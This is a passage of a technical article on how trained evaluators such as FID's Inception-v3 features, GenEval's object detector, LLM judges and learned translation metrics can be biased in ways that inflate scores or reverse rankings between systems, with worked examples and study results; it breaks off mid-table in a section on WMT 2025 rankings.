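# When a learned evaluator's own biases inflate scores

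## How a trained evaluator can reward resemblance instead of quality

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output is used to score another system's output. An image classifier can score an image generator's pictures. A network trained on listeners' ratings can predict how natural a synthetic voice sounds, and one trained on laboratory measurements can predict whether a designed protein will work. For text, the evaluator is now often a judge, which is a large language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judging as a function that takes the item under evaluation and some context, such as a scoring guide or a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference or a written critique.

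A trained evaluator can give higher marks to outputs that resemble its training data, or that someone tuned to score well with it, even when those outputs are no better than the rest. If only one of two competing systems gets the extra marks, the worse one may score higher.

### Why evaluators took over from people and formulas

Human raters are still the reference standard for most of these scores, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. This is a problem for a laboratory that wants a score after every training run.

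The older approach was to score outputs with a fixed formula. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Anyone can rerun them and get the same number, but a good answer in different words earns little credit, and many tasks have no single reference to match. RAND, a policy research institute, reports that traditional metrics fail on open-ended tasks with a scoring rubric. A language model can follow the rubric thousands of times an hour.

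In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 used a language model as judge, compared with 46% in 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against human evaluation, so most papers that rely on a judge give readers no direct way to tell how much its scores differ from people's.

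### The target

The target is the quality that the score stands in for. It might be listeners' ratings for synthetic speech, correctness for exam questions, or a laboratory test result for a protein. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, uses the term "measurement construct" for much the same thing. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to define the construct before they run anything, and warns that automatic grading pulls them towards whatever a machine can score easily. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, similarly distinguish a benchmark task from the "final task" for which it is a proxy.

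Where no objective answer exists, human ratings are usually the best available measure of the target. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) therefore treats experts' ratings as the quantity of interest and a judge's ratings as cheap auxiliary measurements. It also cautions that high agreement between the two does not establish that they rate the same thing. Human raters make mistakes too, but the arithmetic below stays the same if a different target replaces their ratings.

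### The parts of a score

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM, which maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, divides measurement error in two. Systematic error stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. Random error varies unpredictably, and the usual assumption, as JCGM notes, is that it averages out to zero. An evaluator's score divides in the same way:

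score = target quality + evaluator bias + random error

Evaluator bias is the systematic part of the difference between the score and the target. To compare two systems, testers average each system's scores over the test items and subtract one mean from the other. That gives:

gap in mean scores = true gap + (bias for A − bias for B) + remaining random error

The term in brackets is the differential bias, the amount by which the evaluator favours one system over the other. Anything the evaluator adds equally to both systems' scores cancels out in the subtraction.

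Suppose that system A deserves a score of 70 and system B deserves 72. The evaluator adds 5 points to A because A's outputs resemble the evaluator's training data, and adds nothing to B.

| | True worth | Evaluator bias | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | +5 | 75 |
| System B | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Gap, A minus B | −2 | +5 | +3 |

The reported scores are 75 for A and 72 for B, so A wins a comparison it should lose. If the evaluator had added 5 points to both, the scores would be 75 and 77, both too high but in the right order. The order would also be right if it had added 5 points to A and 4 to B, giving 75 and 76. The order flips only when the evaluator's bias favors the worse system by more than the true gap. Close comparisons are therefore the ones at risk, and this evaluator would still rank two systems correctly if their true scores were 15 points apart.

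### What more test items can and cannot do

Random error shrinks as the test grows, but bias does not. Suppose individual scores vary around each system's mean with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently for the two systems. With 100 items per system, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 points. It includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 items per system, the interval runs from about 2.4 to 3.6. The true gap of −2 is just inside the first interval and far outside the second. The 5-point bias is the same in both tests, so the larger one only makes the wrong conclusion look certain.

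Asking the same judge again does not help either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used 12 language models to grade Portuguese and English school essays, with each model grading each essay at least three times. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them steadier but no closer to the human scores.

Bias and noise are different problems, and a noisy evaluator can be safer than a biased one even when it makes more errors. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 300 comparisons between two systems, in which people prefer each system 100 times and call 100 ties. One metric makes 10 errors, all reversals in favour of the first system, and so reports 110 wins for the first and 90 for the second. Another metric makes 20 reversals, 10 in each direction, which cancel out and leave the correct totals of 100 wins each.

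### When the bias falls on both systems

Even a large bias doesn't change a ranking if one judge scores every system and the bias shifts all the scores by the same amount. On Brazilian exam essays with a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were 219 points apart in severity. All 12 still correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

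The bias no longer cancels out when the scores being compared come from two different judges, or from two versions of one judge. In all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested, the new version marked more harshly or more leniently than the old, by up to 133 points. A team that grades last year's system with the old version and this year's with the new one turns a harmless bias into a differential one, even though neither system has changed.

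With pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge that is equally accurate on two versions of a product can still bias their scores by slightly different amounts. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad outputs it fails. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If 63% of the old version's outputs are good and 65% of the new version's are, the judge passes 58.55% of the old and 60.25% of the new, so the true gain of 2 points shrinks to 1.7. When accuracy is equal on both versions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.85, so the order is preserved whenever that number is above zero.

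If the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good outputs, down three points, and everything else stays the same, the new version's pass rate drops to 58.3%. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of a quarter of a point.

When a judge's errors all run in one direction, they narrow the gap between two systems' scores but don't reverse their order, provided that the error rates are the same for both systems. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against ten-item checklists. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked and refused credit for only 0.1% of those present. At those rates, an answer that lacks six items gains about 0.6 of a point and one that lacks two gains about 0.2, so the gap between them narrows from 4 points to about 3.6. In the limiting case, described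 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge that marks every response correct returns a perfect score whatever the true accuracy, so the gap disappears.

### Reversals in real evaluations

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case like the 75-to-72 example. It compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so the true gap could be measured. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind, and the judge Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. Each judge underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen 2.5, so the two errors added together. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the same judges still put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points,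 respectively.

One of those judges comes from the same model line as the system it marked down, so a preference for related models cannot explain the reversal. Differential bias does not always favour the evaluator's own model line. It can arise from any property of the outputs that the evaluator handles less well for one system than for another.

An evaluator that agrees well with people overall can still overrate some systems and underrate others. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, examined XCOMET, a learned translation metric, on Chinese-to-English output from 15 systems. XCOMET had correlated best with human judgements in the 2023 comparison of metrics that supplied the data. They fitted a single curve to convert XCOMET scores into human ratings for all the systems pooled, then measured how far each system's converted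 average was from its average human rating. These errors differed by 2.8 points between the most overrated and most underrated systems, which is large given that people's averages for the best and worst systems were only about 4.5 points apart. XCOMET ranked the system that people placed last 12th and reversed the order of the top two. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to a human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where ratings nearer zero are better.

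Human ratings are still not the better choice in every comparison. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) splits a metric's mistakes about pairs of systems into bias, variance from the finite test set, and noise in the human labels. According to von Däniken and colleagues, that paper found human ratings unbiased but highly variable, and metrics biased but less variable. A small panel of people can therefore miss a large difference in quality between two systems that a mildly biased evaluator detects. But a published score seldom comes with the information needed to tell whether the evaluator's bias is mild.

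### Three routes to differential bias

An evaluator may have learned its features, the patterns it responds to, from a different task or from older data. A system whose outputs happen to share those patterns then scores higher because of the resemblance. This can happen when a network trained on older photographs is used to score image generators.

Developers may also have used the evaluator, or a closely related one, to train a system or select among its outputs. The outputs then take on whatever features raise the score, whether or not those features improve quality. One example is a translation system tuned on the same metric that later ranks it.

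The evaluator and the system it scores may also share a model, a developer or training data, so they tend to use similar wording and make similar mistakes. The clearest example is a language model grading its own answers.

Researchers were tuning systems to evaluation scores before learned evaluators existed. Gulrajani and colleagues cite earlier work on text in which directly optimising BLEU or ROUGE raised the scores without necessarily improving human ratings. Anyone can find a fixed formula's blind spots by reading its definition, but a trained network's are harder to find, and people usually discover them only when they also measure the quality the score is meant to track.

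Contamination also inflates scores and involves training data, but it is a separate problem from evaluator bias. A test is contaminated when a system has met its questions or answers during training and scores higher than it would on unseen ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. The evaluator may be working perfectly in a contaminated test, since the system's answers are correct but no longer indicate what it can do with a new question. New questions will expose contamination but will not remove evaluator bias, because if a system's outputs resemble the evaluator's training data, its outputs on the new questions usually will too.

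## Image generators scored by networks trained on older photographs

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) has been the standard score for image generators since 2017. It relies on Inception-v3, a classifier from the mid-2010s that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a labelled collection first published in 2009. GenEval, a popular test of whether an image contains what its prompt describes, relies on an object detector trained on another photograph collection of the same era. Generators have since changed a great deal while these networks have stayed the same, so both scores now rank some systems in the wrong order.

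### How FID is computed

FID compares a set of real images with a set of generated ones, usually 50,000 of each. As Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, each image goes through Inception-v3, which outputs a probability for every ImageNet class. FID uses the 2,048 numbers that the network produces just before those probabilities, known as the image's features, rather than the probabilities themselves.

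The next step is to summarise each set. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature. The covariance is a table of how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. FID treats each set as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and covariance, and measures the distance between the two:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the real images, m₂ and C₂ are those of the generated ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

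With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If a feature averages 0.5 on real photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.3 on generated ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the distance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A generator can bring this to zero by producing images that give the feature the same mean and standard deviation as real photographs do. The formula doesn't measure whether any particular picture looks right, so the score depends on what the features respond to.

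### Features made for sorting ImageNet

Inception-v3's training rewarded only features that help separate ImageNet's classes. A single linear step turns these features into class scores, so they are closely tied to the classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed FID from both the features and the class scores for many training snapshots of one generator, and the two results were almost perfectly correlated. They also cite earlier work showing that ImageNet classifiers rely much more on texture than on shape.

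ImageNet has several classes of cat but none for a person or a face, yet one of the standard datasets for testing generators, FFHQ, consists of portrait photographs.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that influence a network's output, to find out which parts of a picture affect FID. Because FID is defined only for large sets, they computed the statistics for 49,999 generated images and then added one more. They measured how sensitive the resulting FID was to the network's internal response at each point of an 8-by-8 grid over the added image, and turned the result into a heat map.

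On FFHQ, the regions FID was most sensitive to were mostly outside the face. They matched the area of whatever object Inception-v3 took to be the most likely class, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. The pattern held when the sensitivity maps were averaged over 50,000 generated portraits. On a dataset of cat pictures, the sensitive regions fell on the cat much more often, although FID was still somewhat sensitive to background objects such as a washbasin. In a check on the maps, adding noise to the half of the pixels marked as important raised FID more than adding it to the other half.

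No ImageNet class fits a face, so the network's highest-scoring class for a portrait is an accessory. These poorly fitting classes have been called "fringe" classes. A low FID then requires generated portraits to resemble seat belts, bow ties and oboes about as often as real portraits do.

### Lowering FID by choosing which images to keep

If that account is right, picking images with the right mix of fringe classes should lower FID without improving the generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with the generator StyleGAN2. They first selected images so that each ImageNet class was the network's top guess as often in the generated set as in the real one. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70 on FFHQ and by 8% to 11% on the four other datasets.

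Their stronger version started from 250,000 generated images. They weighted the images to make FID as low as possible, then drew 50,000 with probabilities proportional to the weights, without changing the generator. FID on FFHQ fell from 5.30 to 1.78, but grids of randomly drawn samples showed no clear improvement. They say a drop this large would count as a major breakthrough if a new model achieved it, and should be obvious to anyone looking at the pictures. The images with the highest and lowest weights contained realistic and visibly flawed faces in roughly equal proportions, so the procedure hadn't simply thrown out the bad pictures.

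They then measured the same selections using the same formula but features from other networks. The table's rows are on different scales, so only the percentage changes are comparable between rows.

| Network supplying the features | Trained to sort ImageNet's classes? | Random images | Chosen images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (standard FID) | Yes | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
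| SwAV | No | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | No | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

Although ResNet-50 is a different network from Inception-v3, it registers more than half of the illusory gain because it learned the same classes. CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, registers almost none. The results were similar on the other datasets, with FID falling from 12.96 to 3.59 on photographs of places and from 10.25 to 5.92 on dogs, where the effect was smallest. A small part of the change may be real improvement, but most of it has to come from what Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call the "perceptual null space" of FID, meaning changes that affect the score but that people can't see.

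### Generators that learned from ImageNet classifiers

Nobody publishes a generator whose images were picked this way, so the experiment shows only that the weakness exists. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also found a case where it had affected an ordinary comparison, involving generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. The discriminator in a Projected GAN uses the features of a network already trained on ImageNet classes. This speeds up training and greatly improves FID, but it also directly rewards the generator for reproducing whatever ImageNet features the real images have, including the fringe ones.

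In one comparison on faces, a Projected GAN and StyleGAN2 had about the same FID and a similar range of variation, but the Projected GAN's faces were visibly more distorted. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better when CLIP replaced Inception-v3 in the FID calculation. People had also clearly preferred StyleGAN2 in an earlier study by the Projected GAN's own developers. The Projected GAN's discriminator contained EfficientNet, while FID uses Inception-v3, so the two networks' shared training data was enough to produce the bias.

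Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs, following a run's progress and comparing settings of a single model. They see a danger in using it to compare different architectures or training methods, as leaderboards do. Two versions of one model probably reproduce the fringe classes about equally well, so most of the bias cancels out in a comparison between them.

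FID also has a separate bias that comes from sample size. Using more images reduces this bias, but doesn't remove the one towards ImageNet's classes. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that an FID computed from a finite number of images differs from its true value by an amount that depends on the generator. Two separately trained generators with the same architecture swapped ranks as the number of images changed. Chong and Forsyth remove most of the sample-size bias by computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one.

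### What people thought of 41 generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested FID against human judgement on a much larger scale. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, covering the datasets CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of objects and animals), ImageNet, FFHQ faces and LSUN bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses, each judging whether a single image was real (from the training data) or generated. A model's human error rate is the share of images that people misjudged, so a higher rate means more realistic images, and about 50% would mean that people were guessing.

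Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, had the highest human error rates on three of the four datasets and matched GANs on the fourth, which contained faces. Yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Outside CIFAR10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error rates and any of the common scores computed from Inception-v3's features. The mismatch appeared even on ImageNet, where Inception-v3 should be most reliable because it was trained on that dataset.

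Stein and colleagues found that diversity didn't explain the mismatch between FID and human judgments. FID measures diversity as well as realism, while the participants judged realism alone, so a model that made very convincing pictures of very few things would deserve a worse FID than its human error rate suggests. But when Stein and colleagues measured diversity separately, within each ImageNet class, GigaGAN was further from the training data's diversity than most of the diffusion models and still had a better FID. They also found no sign that people were mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes, or that the leading models on the larger datasets ranked highly because they copied training images.

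Features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied collection of images without class labels, did help. When Stein and colleagues put them into the same formula, the distances matched human error rates much better, and the preference for GANs over diffusion models disappeared. A newer and larger classifier, trained on an expanded ImageNet with many more classes, had much the same blind spots as Inception-v3. The problem therefore seems to come more from learning to sort labelled classes than from the age of the photographs.

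DINOv2 is a considerable improvement, but it still misplaces some models. In their published results, the correlation between DINOv2 distance and human error rate is about −0.93 across the eight bedroom generators (it should be negative, since shorter distances are better). It is about −0.76 for the 11 ImageNet generators and only about −0.50 for the nine face generators. Among the face generators, Projected GAN fooled people 12% of the time and correctly gets a worse distance than StyleGAN2, which fooled them 20% of the time. But LDM, a diffusion model, has the shortest distance even though it fooled people only 19% of the time, compared with 30% for StyleNAT.

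The study also found that the small version of CLIP that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used as a check agreed poorly with the human error rates, although a larger version did much better. Their conclusion doesn't depend on CLIP alone, since people also failed to see the gains measured by FID. But when a second network disagrees with the first, the second isn't necessarily right.

### What image papers report now

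FID is still in general use. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), which is fairly typical of recent practice, reports FID and three companion measures. It also adds a distance based on DINOv2, citing Stein and colleagues for its better match with human judgement. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image collection for training generators, uses the large version of DINOv2 by default. It reports that scores change with the size of the DINOv2 network and with a detail of its design, though the versions broadly agree as evaluators. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version. FID can also change with the copy of Inception-v3 used. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got 5.30 for one generator with the official copy and 3.69 with the copy supplied by PyTorch, a software library.

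Developers can now also optimize generators more strongly for FID by training on it directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) retrained a multi-step image generator to work in one step, using only Fréchet distances as the training signal. Its FID fell from around 300 to 0.72. The paper also reports that the best generators now have better FIDs than real photographs. Their images score as closer to the reference set than a fresh set of real images does, although people can easily tell them from real ones. Models trained on the features of more modern networks produced better-looking images but had worse FIDs.

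Switching to a newer network, DINOv2, removes much of the bias towards ImageNet's classes when scoring generators developed without reference to it. But once developers train a generator on a network's features, that network is no longer a useful check on the generator, however good it was before. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this "Fréchet hacking". A generator tuned to one fixed network's features keeps improving on that network's score, but its scores from networks left out of training improve much more slowly.

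*Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trained several one-step generators to match real images in the features of different networks, including imitations of Inception-v3 and DINOv3. Two of the paper's headline scores used the original Inception-v3 and DINOv3, so it added CLIP and DINOv2 as outside checks. The generator trained with the Inception imitation scored worst among the comparable versions on all but one of the outside measures, and the paper concludes that the generator's FID did not reflect its quality elsewhere. The paper also notes that DINOv2 is too closely related to its successor, DINOv3, to count as a fully independent check, which leaves only CLIP.

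DINOv2 is now also part of some generators. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) studies models that generate in DINOv2's feature space instead of producing pixels directly, and scores them with FID. For these models, FID's older network may be the safer choice, because a DINOv2 distance would score them with the same features they are built to generate.

A Fréchet distance depends on the reference images as well as the feature network. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that giving Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, more denoising steps per image raised its scores from ImageReward, a network trained on people's preferences. The same change made its FID worse when the reference set was COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but better with other reference sets. The feature network was the same throughout, so replacing it would not have settled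 which result was right.

### GenEval's detector

The bias in GenEval also comes from COCO, but it works against newer systems. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) gives a text-to-image model 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of three apples", and reports the share it gets right. The prompts test single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts, positions, and the matching of two colours to two objects.

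The evaluator uses Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO's photographs, to find and outline the objects. The software then blanks out the background, and CLIP classifies each object's colour. To check position, a rule compares the coordinates of the two objects' bounding boxes. An image passes only if the evaluator confirms every requirement in the prompt, so one missed object is enough to fail it.

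*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of GenEval's scoring was fragile from the start. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail, because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much for the position rule. Still, when GenEval came out, its verdicts agreed with people's on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human raters were unanimous. The papers that introduced many well-known generators used it as a main test.

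To see whether the agreement had lasted, Kamath and colleagues ran eight generators on all 553 prompts. For the six that accept longer, more detailed rewrites of a prompt, they also ran a rewritten set. Three people judged every image, giving 23,226 annotations. Each person answered one question about whether the image matched the prompt and another about whether it was well made, so that an ugly but correct image would not be marked down as incorrect. These are the results for the original prompts, with differences calculated before rounding:

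| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 |

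GenEval scores the oldest model slightly higher than people do and the newest models much lower. People rank Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first, 5.4 points ahead of Bagel. GenEval ranks it third, 3.4 points behind Bagel, because the detector lowers Gemini's score by 17.7 points and Bagel's by only 8.9. With rewritten prompts, people again rank Gemini first, at 96.7, while GenEval ranks it fourth of six. Papers typically claim progress on this benchmark based on gains of two or three points, much smaller than these errors.

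Kamath and colleagues call it "benchmark drift" when an evaluator stays the same while the images it judges become less like the ones it was trained on. In COCO, the detector's training data, dining tables are usually seen from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by Bagel, a model released three years later, as a bench, so the correct image failed.

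### How much of the gap is drift?

Part of the growing gap could appear without any change in the images, because an evaluator with a constant error rate underrates good systems more than poor ones. Good systems produce more correct images that it can wrongly reject and fewer incorrect ones that it can wrongly accept. If GenEval had stayed as accurate as it was at release, misclassifying 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones, a model with a true score of 42.5 would get about 45, almost exactly what Stable Diffusion 2.1 got. A model with a true score of 93.1 would get 78.4. Gemini actually got 75.4, so on this assumption most of its 17.7-point shortfall would have appeared without drift. If the error rate at release was really 9%, as the images with unanimous ratings suggest, the predicted score is 85.3, and drift would account for the remaining difference of about 10 points.

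If an evaluator's error rate is the same for every system, its errors shrink the differences between systems but can't reverse their order, as the earlier pass-or-fail example showed. The reversals between Gemini and Bagel therefore suggest, more strongly than the size of the gap does, that the evaluator judges some generators' images less accurately than others'.

With rewritten prompts, the four generators that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art (Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini) all score at least 94.8 with human raters, so they have little room left to improve on this test. The reported scores for the same images are biased downward, ranging from 79.6 to 87.2, and make it look as if there is plenty left to improve. A team that trains its model to close that gap would mostly be training it to draw objects in a way that suits the detector.

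### Correct images marked wrong

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a method that checks a generated image against each requirement in the prompt, then edits it or starts again if something is missing. The method scored 90.0% on GenEval, behind two rival methods at 96.4% and 96.3%. Mun and colleagues gave the 227 failed images to GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, which judged that 190 of them (83.7%) met the prompt.

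GPT-5.5 passed all 16 failed images in the two-object category and 32 of the 36 that had failed on position, but only 29 of the 41 that had failed on colour. In one disputed image, the detector had found no stop sign beside an orange donut. In another, it had counted two apples when the prompt specified three, and in a third, the evaluator had classified a green tennis racket as brown.

The auditor was also a learned evaluator, and nobody checked its judgments against people's. It may have been too lenient, but leniency on the scale reported so far would not explain the result. The judge in Zhu's checklist study gave credit for about one in ten missing items, and at that rate only about 24 of 227 truly wrong images would have passed. The comparison is rough because that judge evaluated text and this one evaluated images.

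The human ratings that Kamath and colleagues collected provide better support. With rewritten prompts, GenEval failed 17.9% of Gemini's images, while people failed only 3.3%. So at least 14.6 of those 17.9 points, or 82% of the failures, must be correct images that GenEval marked wrong. That percentage is very close to GPT-5.5's figure, though for a different generator.

EPIC's rank is still uncertain after the audit. Mun and colleagues caution that 83.7% is the share of failures judged to be mistaken, not the rate at which GenEval rejects correct images. They audited only failures, so they would have missed any wrong images that passed, and they audited only EPIC's. Accepting all 190 verdicts would raise EPIC's score to about 98%, but the two rivals could reach the same level if their failures were audited too.

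### Replacing the detector

GenEval 2, the replacement from Kamath and colleagues, has 800 harder prompts with between three and ten requirements each, and half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO's categories. It uses Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, instead of a detector. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, gives the model one question per requirement and records the probability it assigns to the correct answer. It combines these probabilities with a geometric mean, so a single failure lowers the score sharply. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

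Kamath and colleagues compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, and VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4%.

The new score is also biased, but in the opposite direction for the strongest generators. People judged that Gemini satisfied 31.0% of the prompts in full and Qwen-Image 26.8%, a gap of 4.2 points. Soft-TIFA gives them 44.6 and 33.8, a gap of 10.8. Soft-TIFA averages probabilities, so its scores needn't match the share of correct images, but the wider gap means that its bias differs between the two generators. It also scores Flux.1-dev slightly lower than both Stable Diffusion 3 models, while people rated it slightly higher. The human ratings cover only half of the benchmark, with one rater per image, so differences this small may be noise.

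Question-answering models can drift as well. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each one agreed well with people on image generators released before it, and progressively less well on those released after. This is probably the paper's clearest evidence of drift, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many of the images are correct, so a constant error rate can't explain the decline. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer on an unfamiliar image than a question about the whole scene. Kamath and colleagues expect that it could also drift over a longer period. *SANEval* (2026), a rival benchmark, compared its own scores, GenEval's and those of a third test with people's ratings of the same images, and describes the correlations as modest.

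Mun and colleagues already treat the original GenEval as a secondary result and rely on GenEval 2. But the original remains in use, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still computes GenEval scores with the official Mask2Former detector.

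## Translation systems ranked by the metrics they were tuned on

GenEval's detector misjudged new image generators because it stayed the same while they changed. In machine translation, misjudgments often arise because developers use learned metrics to build their systems as well as to score them. They can use a metric to select training examples, provide the reward during training, or pick the best of several finished translations. If they then evaluate the result with the same metric or a related one, *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference.

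The best public record of translation systems being ranked by the metrics they were tuned on comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Its contest has ranked many of the same systems with automatic metrics and later with human ratings. In 2024, the translation company Unbabel entered Unbabel-Tower70B, which came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but, as Pombal and colleagues report, not in the human ranking. Several of them work at Unbabel.

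The same thing happened to a different system in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Tencent's Hunyuan model, led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters instead favoured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top cluster for 14 of the 16 pairs they rated. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranks overlap too much to separate. The count of 14 excludes human translators, who outranked Gemini in four of those pairs.

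### How AutoRank combines its metrics

The 2025 contest had 60 systems, too many for Kocmi and colleagues to have people rate everything, so they first computed a combined score, AutoRank, usually from five metrics. Two of the five use GEMBA, a standard prompt for having a language model grade a translation, with GPT-4.1 as one judge and Command A as the other. XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24 are networks trained to predict human ratings, and both compare the translation with a reference. CometKiwi-XL also predicts human ratings, but it uses only the source text and the translation.

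These metrics use different scales, so AutoRank converts each one before averaging:

scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

If the median is 82, the 25th percentile 80 and the best score 86, a system that scores 84 gets a scaled score of (84 − 82) / (86 − 80), or about 0.33. Dividing by the distance from the best score to the 25th percentile, instead of to the worst score, keeps one very bad system from compressing the other systems' scaled scores into a narrow range. AutoRank then averages the scaled scores with equal weights and rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. Because AutoRank is a position on this scale rather than a place in the order, a system with an AutoRank of 4.2 may be second or fifth.

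AutoRank used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody has established how reliable the learned metrics are for these languages. The chrF++ metric is a fixed formula that counts the short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

For the human ranking, bilingual annotators marked the errors in each passage as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, they also sorted the errors into categories, and a weighting scheme turned these into a negative score, with zero for no errors. Ranks are given as ranges, so 8–12 means that the ratings don't show where between eighth and twelfth the system belongs.

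The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems the annotators saw. They took the eight best "constrained" systems, those with openly licensed weights and no more than 20 billion parameters, then added others in AutoRank order until they had about 18. For the remaining systems, the automatic rank was the official result. A good system would therefore never have reached a human rater if the metrics scored it far too low.

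### Where the 2025 leader held its place and where it fell

Shy-hunyuan-MT led AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human ratings, but its human rank range included first place in only two, Italian and Korean. The table shows six of the 16 pairs, all from English. The last column gives the correlation between annotators who rated the same passages.

| Target language | AutoRank | Human rank | Human score | Best machine's score | Annotator agreement |
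|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.0 | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.5 (itself) | not given |
| Italian | 1.0 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 0.51 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 0.69 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 0.28 |
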